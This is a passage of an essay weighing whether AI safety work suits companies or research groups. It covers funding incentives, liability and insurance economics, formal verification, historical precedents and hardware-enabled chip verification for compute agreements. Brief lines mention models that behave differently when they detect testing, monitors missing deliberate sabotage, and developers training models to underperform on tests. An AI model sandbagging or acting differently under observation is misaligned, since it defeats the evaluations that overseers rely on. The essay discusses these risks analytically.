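Another objection, from one commenter, is that safety founders should be cautious people because the harm they might do has no fixed limit. Investors like bold founders because an investor can lose only the money invested, while a success can repay it many times over. If an investor puts $1 million into each of ten companies, nine fail, and the tenth makes a profit of $50 million, the investor is $41 million ahead. If one of the failed companies also did $100 million of damage to other people, the investor would still be $41 million ahead, but the world would be $59 million worse off.

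Kidd doubts that most safety start-ups could do much harm because, as AE Studio argued, one small company adds little to the capabilities work already under way. He makes exceptions for a new frontier developer and for an advocacy group that damages the cause. His reply is convincing for a company selling software to monitor AI agents, but less so for one whose product directly helps developers train stronger models.

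Founders can also do without a huge market. Andon Labs advises companies with few potential customers to charge more, especially since a safety company may have no competitors. Higher prices make a small company easier to sustain, though they won't satisfy an investor who wants a very large one. Builders can fairly say that grant proposals have to sound impressive too.

### Apollo Research and the competition for staff

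Apollo Research considered whether to operate as a company, and Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, explained its reasoning in an online discussion of for-profit safety work. When an organisation plans to fund research by selling a product, staff tend to be assigned to the product when both need them, because the organisation may not survive without it. Investors, growth and status all create immediate pressure to make money. Hobbhahn thought the pressure to do useful safety research was much less tangible.

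His second example was closer to Apollo's own work testing models. Suppose a company sets out to test the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few developers make such models. Many more businesses use weaker ones and would pay well to have their own applications tested, so the company can earn more by testing systems that are less likely to be dangerous.

Hobbhahn also worried that people find such decisions easy to justify at the time. A new product line can be described as a way to support the research, and sometimes it is. But it may bring in investors who care only about the product and employees who only want to ship it, and after a few such decisions the company may struggle to return to its original work. He concluded that profitable safety work is possible but hard. A founder should be confident that profit and safety will stay compatible when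 money is short, build a team that will resist the pull away from safety, and accept money only from funders who believe in the mission.

Another participant replied that this showed only that people could do better research if they didn't have to worry about money. Without another source of funding, the realistic alternative might be a day job and research at night. That reply was strong when donors were scarce, but it will be weaker if philanthropic funding grows a hundredfold, as Manifund now expects. Even then, some research may need more money than donors or universities can provide. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

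Growth also complicates the argument. A research group of ten that became a company of forty would still have ten researchers if a quarter of its staff did research. But Hobbhahn's point about weaker models would still apply, because those ten might spend their time on questions that mattered mainly to customers.

The effect on the whole field depends on where companies find their staff. In defending companies that keep their findings secret, Mawby and Landes assume that companies bring new people into safety rather than just taking them from nonprofits. But they also praise companies for offering shares to talented technical staff, which will attract nonprofit researchers as well as newcomers. The assumption is most likely to hold for hard technology. An engineer who has spent a career designing chips was probably never going to join an interpretability team, so a hardware company that hires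 her takes little away from AI safety research.

### When recruiting backfires

The builders' case relies on the idea that a good founder or recruiter multiplies other people's work. Adam Scholl, a researcher, once relied on the same idea. He spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops. At the time, he worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and helped run the workshops.

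Scholl's most obvious effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at the start of their conversations and had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning and joined OpenAI to work on capabilities, and was still doing that work when Scholl told the story in reply to Kidd.

Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. He compares it with the career of Fritz Haber, a chemist whose discoveries helped to produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and so may have both saved and killed millions. Scholl thinks recruiters face an especially high risk of this, because they spend a few hours with someone who may then work for decades, know little about that person's reasons, and have almost no control over their later choices. The people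 who are easiest to persuade quickly may also be the most confused about what would help.

One story cannot show how often this happens. Scholl guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, and thinks their main failing was having little effect. The story is evidence against trusting any multiplier, whoever runs it. It doesn't clearly favour researchers over founders, because AIRCS was recruiting for a research institute.

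Kidd estimated that about 2% of alumni of MATS, his own programme, work on capabilities at frontier developers, while 80% work on AI safety, including 22% who do so at for-profit companies. On these figures, each person working on capabilities would have to undo the work of 40 people in safety to cancel the programme's benefit. But some critics think safety work inside companies mainly makes those companies look responsible. If all of that work were as harmful as capabilities work, 24% of alumni would be doing harm and 58% would be doing good, or about 2.4 helpful people for each harmful one. This assumption is extreme, since the 22% includes people outside the frontier developers, but the case for recruiting still depends heavily on what one thinks of company safety teams.

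Fast growth may also damage the field gradually. A commenter on Kidd's essay argued that newcomers need time to absorb a field's knowledge before they can teach it to the next arrivals. The field has been growing by 25% a year. At that rate, if nobody left, a fifth of its members would be in their first year. Growing a hundredfold in eight years would take 78% growth a year, which would raise that share to about 44%.

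Kidd is not worried about this. He points out that frontier developers doubled or tripled in size each year, so at least half their staff would have been new. He also thinks training programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards high while more people apply. A critic replied that frontier developers can select people more easily because they care less about whether a recruit shares the mission. Kidd's most detailed critic added that rejected applicants have reasons to learn how to look suitable, which makes every later selection less reliable. Kidd and this critic have different impressions of whether that has already happened at MATS.

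Research can also backfire. A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay feared that developers would respond to each new alignment technique by racing harder, which would leave the level of risk unchanged. If that happened, keeping researchers in charge would not remove the danger that Scholl described.

### Who corrects a nonprofit?

In another reply to Kidd, a commenter argues that a founder without a strong view of the problem might go wrong even in a nonprofit. Safety nonprofits have no market to correct them, and most of their feedback comes from funders, frontier developers and prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area. The commenter believes that these influences overlap. Jobs at frontier developers carry the most prestige, and an organisation that wants to grow very large needs Open Philanthropy, whose outlook the commenter considers close to Anthropic's. A founder who mainly wants to grow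 the organisation will therefore tend to do work that developers or Open Philanthropy like.

The commenter's claim that most AI safety work, weighted by quality, already takes place at frontier developers is hard to check. McAleese counted only about 90 of roughly 600 technical safety staff there, so the claim holds only if their work is much better on average or his company figures are far too low. The point about funding has better support, because Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in twelve times as many conference papers on safety as the next philanthropic funder.

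But those were research papers. Most of the complaint also applies to research groups, which seek money from the same funder, hope for praise from the same people and lose staff to the same companies. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who has plans for a better way to distribute grants, told Chen that philanthropy is "one of the most cursed games".

Research groups have two partial defences against pressure from funders. The first is that a small group needs less money, so it can more easily refuse a grant that comes with the wrong priorities. One commenter, discussing projects that describe themselves in terms their funder will like, guessed that only about 200 people are competent enough to lead such work with Open Philanthropy's enthusiastic support. People that scarce could bargain with funders or keep their groups small. The second defence is that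 an experiment can show a claim is false even if the researcher believed it or the funder hoped it was true, though it can't show that the question was worth asking.

Mawby and Landes think the lack of correction is worse for research groups than for companies, because a paper can go unused without anyone noticing, while others can learn from a company's public bankruptcy. A commenter with long experience on charity boards similarly said that the typical new nonprofit makes no difference to its chosen problem and seldom finds out.

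But visible failure is useful only if it reveals the right mistake. Bankruptcy shows that customers would not pay enough. A company that sells well while making AI more dangerous does not go bankrupt, so its failure can be as hard to notice as a researcher's and do more harm. Mawby and Landes accept part of this, describing most nonprofit failures as benign because they mainly waste time, whereas a company can acquire vast resources and misuse them.

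*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on donors in this field, notes that some of the harms they want to prevent may appear only in the future, which limits what anyone can learn now about which strategies work. Both forms of organisation face this difficulty. It supports giving authority to people with good judgement about the problem, but it also makes good judgement hard to recognise. A researcher's reputation may reflect the opinions of colleagues who have had no better feedback on what works.

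### What the researchers' side concedes

Most of the people who make these arguments do not want fewer organisations. Kidd's most detailed critic says that many more people should found them. Nanda says he is very excited for there to be more good founders, but he objects to encouraging junior people loudly and indiscriminately. One of Apollo's founders has gone further, arguing in a personal capacity that AI safety needs more organisations because existing ones are not growing fast enough to employ the available talent, which is close to Kidd's first premise.

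The remaining disagreement is about who should start these organisations and what they should work on. The commenter who described the feedback problem would mostly trust people closer to research, including "reluctant founders" who build a team because they see more work that needs doing than they can do themselves. Another commenter agrees with Kidd that the field undervalues building, but sees little use in a fifth evaluations company or a fourth interpretability laboratory and thinks founders should look for a problem that everyone else has neglected.

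These conditions do not exclude builders of hard technology. Nanda accepts people without much AI safety expertise starting an organisation if they have a co-founder who does. An engineer who has brought a secure chip into production could meet his condition by co-founding with a researcher who knows what the chip needs to prove.

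## Which safety problems suit companies and which suit research groups

Builders and researchers tend to argue from different examples. A builder may have in mind a casing that stops thieves from opening a chip, while a researcher is thinking of a theory of how an AI system comes to have its goals. Each can be right about his or her own example. On a third view, companies should therefore lead on some problems and research groups on others, depending on the answers to four questions:

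1. Can the seller withhold the result from people who do not pay?
2. Does the buyer bear the harm that the product prevents?
3. Can the buyer tell good work from bad?
4. Must somebody manufacture something, or run it at large scale?

A company is well placed to lead when it can charge for its work, its customers bear the harm, and those customers can judge what they are buying. Manifund advises founders to ask what they can withhold and who can pay. The bank with the monitoring software had little reason to pay for other people's safety. Even a buyer who wants protection may choose a worthless product because it looks like a good one and costs less.

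The need to manufacture a device, such as one for inspecting data centres, shows who should build it but not who should decide what it must do.

A problem that markets neglect doesn't necessarily attract a well-funded research group either. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that governments, like markets, are likely to underinvest in reducing the risk of human extinction. Much of the benefit goes to future generations and other countries, so a country that funds this work pays the full cost but receives only a fraction of the benefit.

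### Six kinds of safety work

The answers below are judgements, and several depend on current law and technology. The last row concerns software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code obeys a stated rule. Its example, &Truth, is a new company founded by two academics and a financier.

| Work | Can the seller withhold it? | Does the buyer bear the harm? | Can the buyer judge it? | Manufacturing or scale? | Suited to | Example |
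|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | No | A small share | Rarely | No | Research group | Alignment Research Center |
| Interpretability | Tools yes, findings no | Partly | For today's faults | Much computing power | Both | Goodfire |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Partly | A small share | Developers can, the public can't | Some computing power | Research group or government | UK AI Security Institute |
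| Protection of model weights | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, both | Company, to a public standard | TamperSec |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Yes | Mostly | For common failures | Scale | Company | Gray Swan AI |
| Software verification | Mostly | Usually | Unusually well | Much computing power | Company, using open research | &Truth |

Alignment theory is the study of why an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and what would rule that out. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, works on it. A good result would protect the public only if every developer used it, so charging for access would defeat much of the purpose.

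Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, is more optimistic about what markets will do. He announced his move to OpenAI on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He argues that alignment makes models more useful, so developers have a commercial reason to work on it. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a rebuttal of Ball, replies that he has confused alignment with control. Customers can see control, such as a filter or a refusal to help make a weapon, but nobody can yet prove that a model shares its makers' values instead of just behaving well under observation. Ball is probably right about the faults that customers notice, which developers do work hard on, but developing the theory needed for the less visible ones still looks like a job for research groups.

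In interpretability, Goodfire can sell a tool that helps a customer find out why its model makes a particular mistake, and the customer can check whether the mistake goes away. A general finding about how models represent deception is a public good once published, and if Goodfire kept it secret, other developers couldn't use it to make their models safer. The same people could do both kinds of work, although Hobbhahn's warning that staff drift towards the product would apply.

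Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can pay for an evaluation and keep the results private, but the people who most need the warning are outside the company. The developer may also be paying for results that delay its own launch. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for anyone to verify their claims, so an outsider may be unable to tell a rigorous test from a lenient one. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so it does not need developers as customers. METR, a nonprofit, and Irregular, a company, have found other ways to pay for testing.

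A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its maker's safeguards. The developer would lose part of its commercial lead, so it will pay for some protection, but it has less reason to pay to prevent harm the thief might do to other people. Making tamper-proof casings like TamperSec's takes engineers and factories, and a buyer can test the casings by hiring people to try to break them. It is probably best for companies to build the protection and for a government to set how strong it must be. Chip verification raises a similar question about who should write the specification.

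Monitoring is the easiest category for companies. Manifund names Gray Swan AI among firms that already sell interpretability, monitoring or security-testing services to developers and other businesses. Customers will soon notice if a monitor misses ordinary errors, but not if it would miss rare, deliberate sabotage. Regulation can make customers better judges of what they buy. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to have independent staff challenge their models, including those bought from outside suppliers. Such staff make it harder to sell a bank a poor monitor.

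Companies do fairly well in this table, but hard-technology founders do less well. Only protecting model weights clearly requires a factory. Monitoring and software verification suit companies because customers can pay for the product and judge it, but a software founder can sell to those customers just as well as someone who has built chips.

### A safeguard worth building that nobody buys

A safety product can fail to sell even when it works perfectly and the customer is rich. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes Ball imagining that Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, releases a model that an attacker uses to do $5 trillion of damage. A court could order the company to pay for all of it, but the company would go bankrupt after paying less than a fifth.

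Suppose the chance of this happening is 1 in 1,000 each year, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic. The expected damage is $5 trillion divided by 1,000, or $5 billion a year. The firm cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $800 billion divided by 1,000, or $0.8 billion a year. Suppose also that a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would remove the risk. Society would gain $3 billion a year on average, but the firm would be at least $1.2 billion a year worse off, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard if it considered only its own finances.

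Baker's own calculation uses a chance of 1 in 10,000. He assumes the firm can lose at most $400 billion, because much of a company's value is goodwill that would vanish before the lawsuits finished. The expected damage is then $500 million, but the firm would bear only $40 million of it.

Baker also considers safeguards that a firm can buy in small amounts, with each extra dollar reducing the risk by less than the one before. His numbers imply that every $20 million spent cuts the remaining risk about tenfold. The firm would stop at $13.3 million, where another dollar would save it less than a dollar. About $109 million of expected damage to society would remain (his figure of $122 million seems to include the firm's spending). If the firm had to bear all the damage, it would spend $35.2 million and leave only $8.7 million of expected damage, so an extra $22 million spent on safety would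 prevent about $100 million of expected damage.

The outcome is better in Baker's version than in the example of the $2 billion safeguard. Even the self-interested firm removes nearly four-fifths of the risk, because the first precautions are cheap and very effective. The market fails most badly when a safeguard is expensive and useless until it is fully paid for, which may be true of a high-security data centre.

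In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell argued that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. The law professor Gabriel Weil applied similar reasoning to AI companies in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He said that an AI company would lose much less from the destruction of the world than everyone else would, and that companies also don't bear the full cost of some lesser harms.

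The example depends heavily on the size of the disaster. *Who Pays?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes AI-assisted attackers causing "billions in damage", roughly a thousandth of Ball's figure. An $800 billion firm could pay for a $50 billion attack in full. Ordinary liability would then give it the right incentive, provided courts held it responsible for what its customer did.

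### How law changes what a firm will buy

Making the firm liable for all the damage does not solve the problem by itself, because the $0.8 billion figure is already based on the firm losing everything. One of Weil's proposals is for courts to award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals a danger too large for anyone to insure. In the example, the firm escapes liability for $4.2 billion of expected damage a year. If a smaller accident of this kind had a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $210 billion to each award to make up the difference. The firm could still pay that, so the safeguard would become worth buying.

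A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make other frontier developers pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not. Together they would face the remaining $4.2 billion of expected cost, so they would have reason to pay for the $2 billion safeguard themselves or press the careless firm to adopt it. This would work only if the others had $4.2 trillion to lose and could see what their rival was doing. The secrecy that Kierans and colleagues describe would make it difficult for them to see this.

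Insurance would turn the rare disaster into a regular bill. An insurer covering the whole $5 trillion would have to charge about $5 billion a year, plus its costs, but could charge almost nothing for this risk once the safeguard was in place. The firm would then save $3 billion a year by buying the safeguard. But no firm would choose to pay $5 billion for insurance against a loss that can cost it only $0.8 billion. Weil and Arnold (2025) made a related point to a Californian policy group that they thought had wrongly suggested insurance could make companies bear their costs without liability.

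Insurers may not want the business either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents, because insurers don't know how often losses occur or how large they are. Cyber insurers had the same problem, according to the Institute for Law & AI, since most of their potential customers did not have to report attacks and preferred to keep them secret. For the largest losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which makes American nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident.

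AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. Each AI developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on its safety practices, so better safeguards would lower its bill.

These schemes would also change who can sell evaluations. An insurer or bondholder loses money if a test misses a real danger, so it has a reason to pay for a strict one. A testing company with insurers as customers would therefore have better incentives than one paid by developers. Working out which tests predict disasters that have never happened would still be mostly a research problem.

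A regulator could avoid the pricing problem by requiring the safeguard. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the event is inadequate and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce those dangers properly.

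Ball prefers a market in private certifiers. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his plan. The government would license organisations to set standards, and developers that chose to meet them would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In the example, that protection would remove most of the $0.8 billion the firm stood to lose, so the firm would have even less reason to buy the $2 billion safeguard unless the certifier required it.

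Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that certifiers would insist, because the firms they assess would pay them. He compares them to credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from banks for rating mortgage investments and gave top ratings to many that failed in 2008. Stout would rather monitor who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks use, and distribute defensive AI tools widely. Companies could supply both, but these measures would do little about a model that caused harm without a malicious user.

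### Academics who sell proofs

Formal verification is the clearest example of how work can move from universities into companies. A formal proof shows that a program follows a rule in every case, not just the cases someone thought to test, as long as the rule and the assumptions are right. The method has been too expensive for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took researchers roughly 20 person-years in the 2000s.

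AI systems can now write many of the proofs. Nobody has to trust the AI, because a separate and much simpler program checks each step. Software buyers rarely get such a reliable test of quality.

TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports that the company emerged in October 2026 with $70 million of seed funding. Its founders are Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, and Chris Hsu, who used to run an investment firm. The company says that AI makes proof work at least 100 times faster and that its own methods add another factor of 100. If both were true, the seL4 proof would take about four hours, but nobody independent has confirmed either figure. &Truth has not announced a product, a customer or the names of its investors, so the funding shows that investors believe in the founders, but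 not yet that the method sells.

The company is building what it calls a specification factory, which would turn a customer's requirements into rules precise enough to prove. It also plans to give away its basic libraries, which describe programming languages and systems in mathematical terms and will build on Lean, an existing open-source proof system. These libraries are a public good of the kind universities often produce. A company can charge for applying such tools to a customer's own code even if the tools are free.

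Harmonic has moved in the same direction from pure mathematics. CNA reported in October 2026 that Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, could now verify programs written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said Aristotle had rebuilt part of the laboratory's reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a short prompt. Harmonic was co-founded by Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading company Robinhood, and was worth $1.45 billion at its last reported funding round.

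Chip makers are natural customers because they pay for their own mistakes. Intel took a $475 million charge after a division flaw in its Pentium processor came to light in 1994, and a finished chip is harder to fix with a software update than a web page is. This is one of the few places where the table's software row overlaps with hard technology, though the people building Aristotle work on AI and mathematics, not chip making.

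Sequent, a smaller company, already has a paying customer. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, traces the company to a mistake by Charles Cooper, now its chief executive. In 2021 he accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a language used for cryptocurrency contracts. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, offered to help prove the compiler correct, and the two went on to build Sequent. Its tool has now proved that no user of one type of Curve pool can take more than a set amount from depositors. Curve can judge that guarantee and, after the earlier theft, has good reason to value it.

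The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof concerns a mathematical description, not the physical machine. Andrew Dickson applied this argument to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody can gather complete enough information about the physical world to prove that an AI system's actions in it will be safe. For example, a proof that a laboratory's software follows its rules would not show that those rules prevent every shipment of a dangerous molecule.

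Errors in formally verified systems also tend to occur in the parts the proofs don't cover. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, in places such as the specifications and the unverified code that connected the systems to the outside world. They found none in the protocols the proofs covered. Supporters of formal verification can fairly find this encouraging, because it shows where to look for mistakes.

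The hardest part for AI safety is writing the rule. "No user may withdraw more than their balance" has an exact meaning, but nobody has an exact definition of deceiving a person. At DeepMind, Kumar studied how AI systems find shortcuts that satisfy the wording of a rule but miss its purpose. Size is also a problem. Barrett helped create Reluplex, a 2017 method that proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 artificial neurons each, while frontier models have billions of parameters.

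For now, these companies can help secure the software around an AI model, such as the code that limits which files and networks it can reach. They are much less able to show that the model itself has safe goals, so alignment theory stays with research groups.

### The safety lamp, the seat belt and the testing laboratory

Older industries offer some evidence of how these divisions of labour work in practice. In 1812 an explosion of firedamp, the flammable gas found in coal seams, killed 92 people at Felling colliery in north-east England. Local campaigners asked Humphry Davy, the most famous chemist in Britain, for help. He found that a flame will not normally pass through fine wire gauze, because the metal cools it. In late 1815 he announced a lamp based on this work.

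George Stephenson, an engineer at nearby Killingworth colliery with little formal schooling, had tried his own safety lamp underground a few weeks earlier. He had reached a similar design by testing lamps in the gas that leaked from the mine. The two men's supporters argued for years about who deserved the credit. The case doesn't favor either side on the question of who should lead, since theory and practical trial produced nearly the same design at nearly the same time.

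A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that accidents in the mines of Durham and Northumberland had killed 447 people in the 18 years before the lamp was introduced and 538 in the 18 years after. Owners used the lamps to work gassy seams that had been too dangerous before, and some relied on them instead of improving ventilation. Miners sometimes opened the lamps to get more light, and damaged gauze could let the flame through. Coal production also grew, so the figures don't prove that the lamp made an hour underground more dangerous. But they show that a working safeguard may fail to reduce deaths if the people who decide how to use it don't bear the risk. Parliament introduced mine inspectors in 1850 and general rules on ventilation in 1855.

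The comparison fails because firedamp behaves consistently. Davy could burn a sample in his laboratory and expect the gas underground to burn the same way. Developers keep changing AI models, however, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

People who favour safety companies often prefer the example of Volvo. Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejector seats for aircraft, developed its three-point seat belt, which Volvo put into cars in 1959. The company let other manufacturers use the patent for free, and Volvo's admirers credit the belt with saving about a million lives. But the three-point belt began partly outside any company. Hugh DeHaven, a pioneer of research into crash injuries, and Roger Griswold had patented an earlier version with a less practical buckle in 1955.

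Volvo's generosity also wasn't enough to make people wear the belt. The United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but only about one in seven front-seat occupants wore one in the early 1980s, before states began to make wearing them compulsory. The Australian state of Victoria had done so in 1970. When Britain did the same for front seats in 1983, use rose from around 40% to more than 90%.

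The seat belt is a good precedent for a company inventing a safeguard and a government spreading it. But a seat belt protects the person wearing it, costs little and does not slow the car. An AI safeguard may protect strangers and delay a developer's next product, so competitors have more reason to refuse it even if the design is free. Crashes are also common enough that Bohlin could later study 28,000 of them, but there is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes to learn from.

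Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent for AI evaluations. In 1893, insurers worried that the electric lights and new wiring at the Chicago World's Fair would cause fires, and an electrical engineer named William Henry Merrill inspected them. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money. It tested products and later wrote standards for them, and manufacturers came to pay for its mark because insurers, inspectors and shops wanted to see it. It was a nonprofit for more than a century before it moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012. Merrill was a technical expert who founded an organisation, so both sides of this debate can cite him. His backers' incentives mattered more than his profession, because insurers would have to pay for the fires that his tests failed to prevent.

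AI developers do not yet have insurers eager to do this, and CSIS describes the insurance industry as retreating from AI developers. Fires were frequent, so insurers could see whether approved products burned less often. Underwriters Laboratories could also afford to lose a difficult client because it had thousands of others. A company that tests the most advanced AI models has few possible customers, and losing one may cost it a large part of its income.

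## Verifying chips and securing data centres

The case for hard-technology builders is strongest where the safeguard is a physical object. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any AI model above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its code, training data or model weights. Two companies that made the same agreement would have the same problem. Either pair would need equipment that could confirm that a data centre was complying and reveal nothing else about it.

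A neutral inspector could manage without such equipment by examining everything and reporting only whether each side had kept its promise. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple doubt that the major powers could agree on an inspector they would trust that far, and propose building the inspector's function into the hardware instead.

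They also used a simple model to estimate when states would keep such an agreement. It would hold if others detected cheating early enough that the cheater had at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if an uncontrolled race carried at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and if winning was less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the present balance of power. If the agreement scores 1, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0, cheating is worth roughly 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, almost the same as complying. Of these factors, engineers can change only the speed of detection. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. The scores are guesses about what governments want, and a government that thought catastrophe unlikely would find cheating more attractive.

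### How a chip proves what it is running

Some of the necessary technology is already on sale. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and its software, works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip, where the owner cannot read it, and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
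3. An outsider who wants proof sends the chip a new random number, which shows that the answer is fresh.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

The outsider now knows that a genuine chip is running a particular program, but has learned nothing about the data the program is working on. Aarne points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that processors, AI chips and network chips can already prove in this way that they are genuine and have the latest security updates.

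Confidential computing adds a protected area inside the processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. A hospital could use one to analyse patient records on a rented chip. The hospital would first check the chip's attestation, then release the key to the records only to the program it had approved.

The same method could let an outside tester evaluate a developer's model without either having to trust the other. The developer would load its model weights into the protected area, and the tester would load its questions. Neither would see what the other had loaded, and both would receive a signed score.

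This kind of proof covers only what happens inside the protected area. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that the proof cannot stop a developer from running a different program elsewhere. In April 2025, Nvidia offered an early version of the technology for a single server and did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using the technology to produce credible records of how developers had trained their models. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They don't think it is enough against a government with unlimited access to its own machines.

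### A small chip that watches a large one

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal for chip verification that rival states could trust. The design combines a guarantee processor, a secure enclosure and rules that the parties can update.

The guarantee processor is a small chip that sits between the AI chip, or accelerator, and the outside world. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it, so it can record, encrypt and sign that data. It would be simple enough that its makers could publish the whole design, which foreign experts could then compare with chips picked at random. It can check the accelerator's work by recomputing only a random sample and comparing the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to match one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, or about half a percent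 of the chip's capacity.

The secure enclosure surrounds both chips. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has interfered with it. This is enough for checking past behaviour, because a state that wants to cheat secretly must avoid leaving traces on thousands of devices. A promise about future behaviour needs stronger protection, because a state might break it openly. The designers therefore propose a tamper-responsive enclosure, which wipes the secret keys when it detects interference and can permanently disable the accelerator. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

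Negotiators cannot know which rules they will need in five years, so the rules have to be changeable. The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it. If five states shared control and four had to sign, no single state could impose or block a rule. The parties could set a lower threshold for small adjustments. To make sure everyone installed the changes, each accelerator might need a new licence every three months or so to keep working.

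Licences would give the states that issue them a great deal of power over everyone else's chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system of this kind could lead to serious abuse, and they offer several protections. The parties could leave out enforcement and use the devices only to produce signed statements. They could also give every chip a slower basic mode that nobody could take away, but then they could not repair a security flaw in that mode without each owner's cooperation.

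Even a perfect device would leave some questions to researchers. A guarantee processor can't detect whether someone is searching a program for flaws to fix them or to exploit them, because the computation is the same. It can prove that a model was given a particular test, but not that the test was good. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that still work when a developer has trained a model to underperform on them.

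### Counting the work of many chips

A limit on model size shows how the parts would work together. Regulators often use the number of arithmetic operations in training as a rough measure of how capable a model will be. Counting these operations on one chip is fairly easy, but a large training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

One solution would be to record every operation on every chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would produce about 10 kilobytes of data per chip each second, so 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte every second to a record that each device had to store. They therefore suggest keeping a running list of totals:

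1. The operator restarts every chip, which clears any stored data.
2. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new identity number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it attaches its list, which contains the count of every chip that could have influenced that data.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own list. If a chip is already there, the processor keeps the higher of the two counts.

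Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the messages carried only a total, A would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000, although the two chips had done only 3,000 operations. If the messages instead list each chip's count, A receives "A: 2,000, B: 1,000", counts its own operations only once, and gets the right total. If A had done another 500 operations while waiting, it would keep its own higher count of 2,500, and the total would be 3,500.

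At the end of a training run, the guarantee processors can sign a certificate that the run stayed below the agreed limit, without revealing the exact number. Data from outside the cluster has to be checked separately, because producing it may have taken a lot of computation. An auditor could inspect samples and vouch for where the data came from.

This bookkeeping takes a few lines of code. Making each count trustworthy when a hostile government owns the hardware is harder, and depends on the chip and its enclosure.

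### Who drew the plans, and what exists

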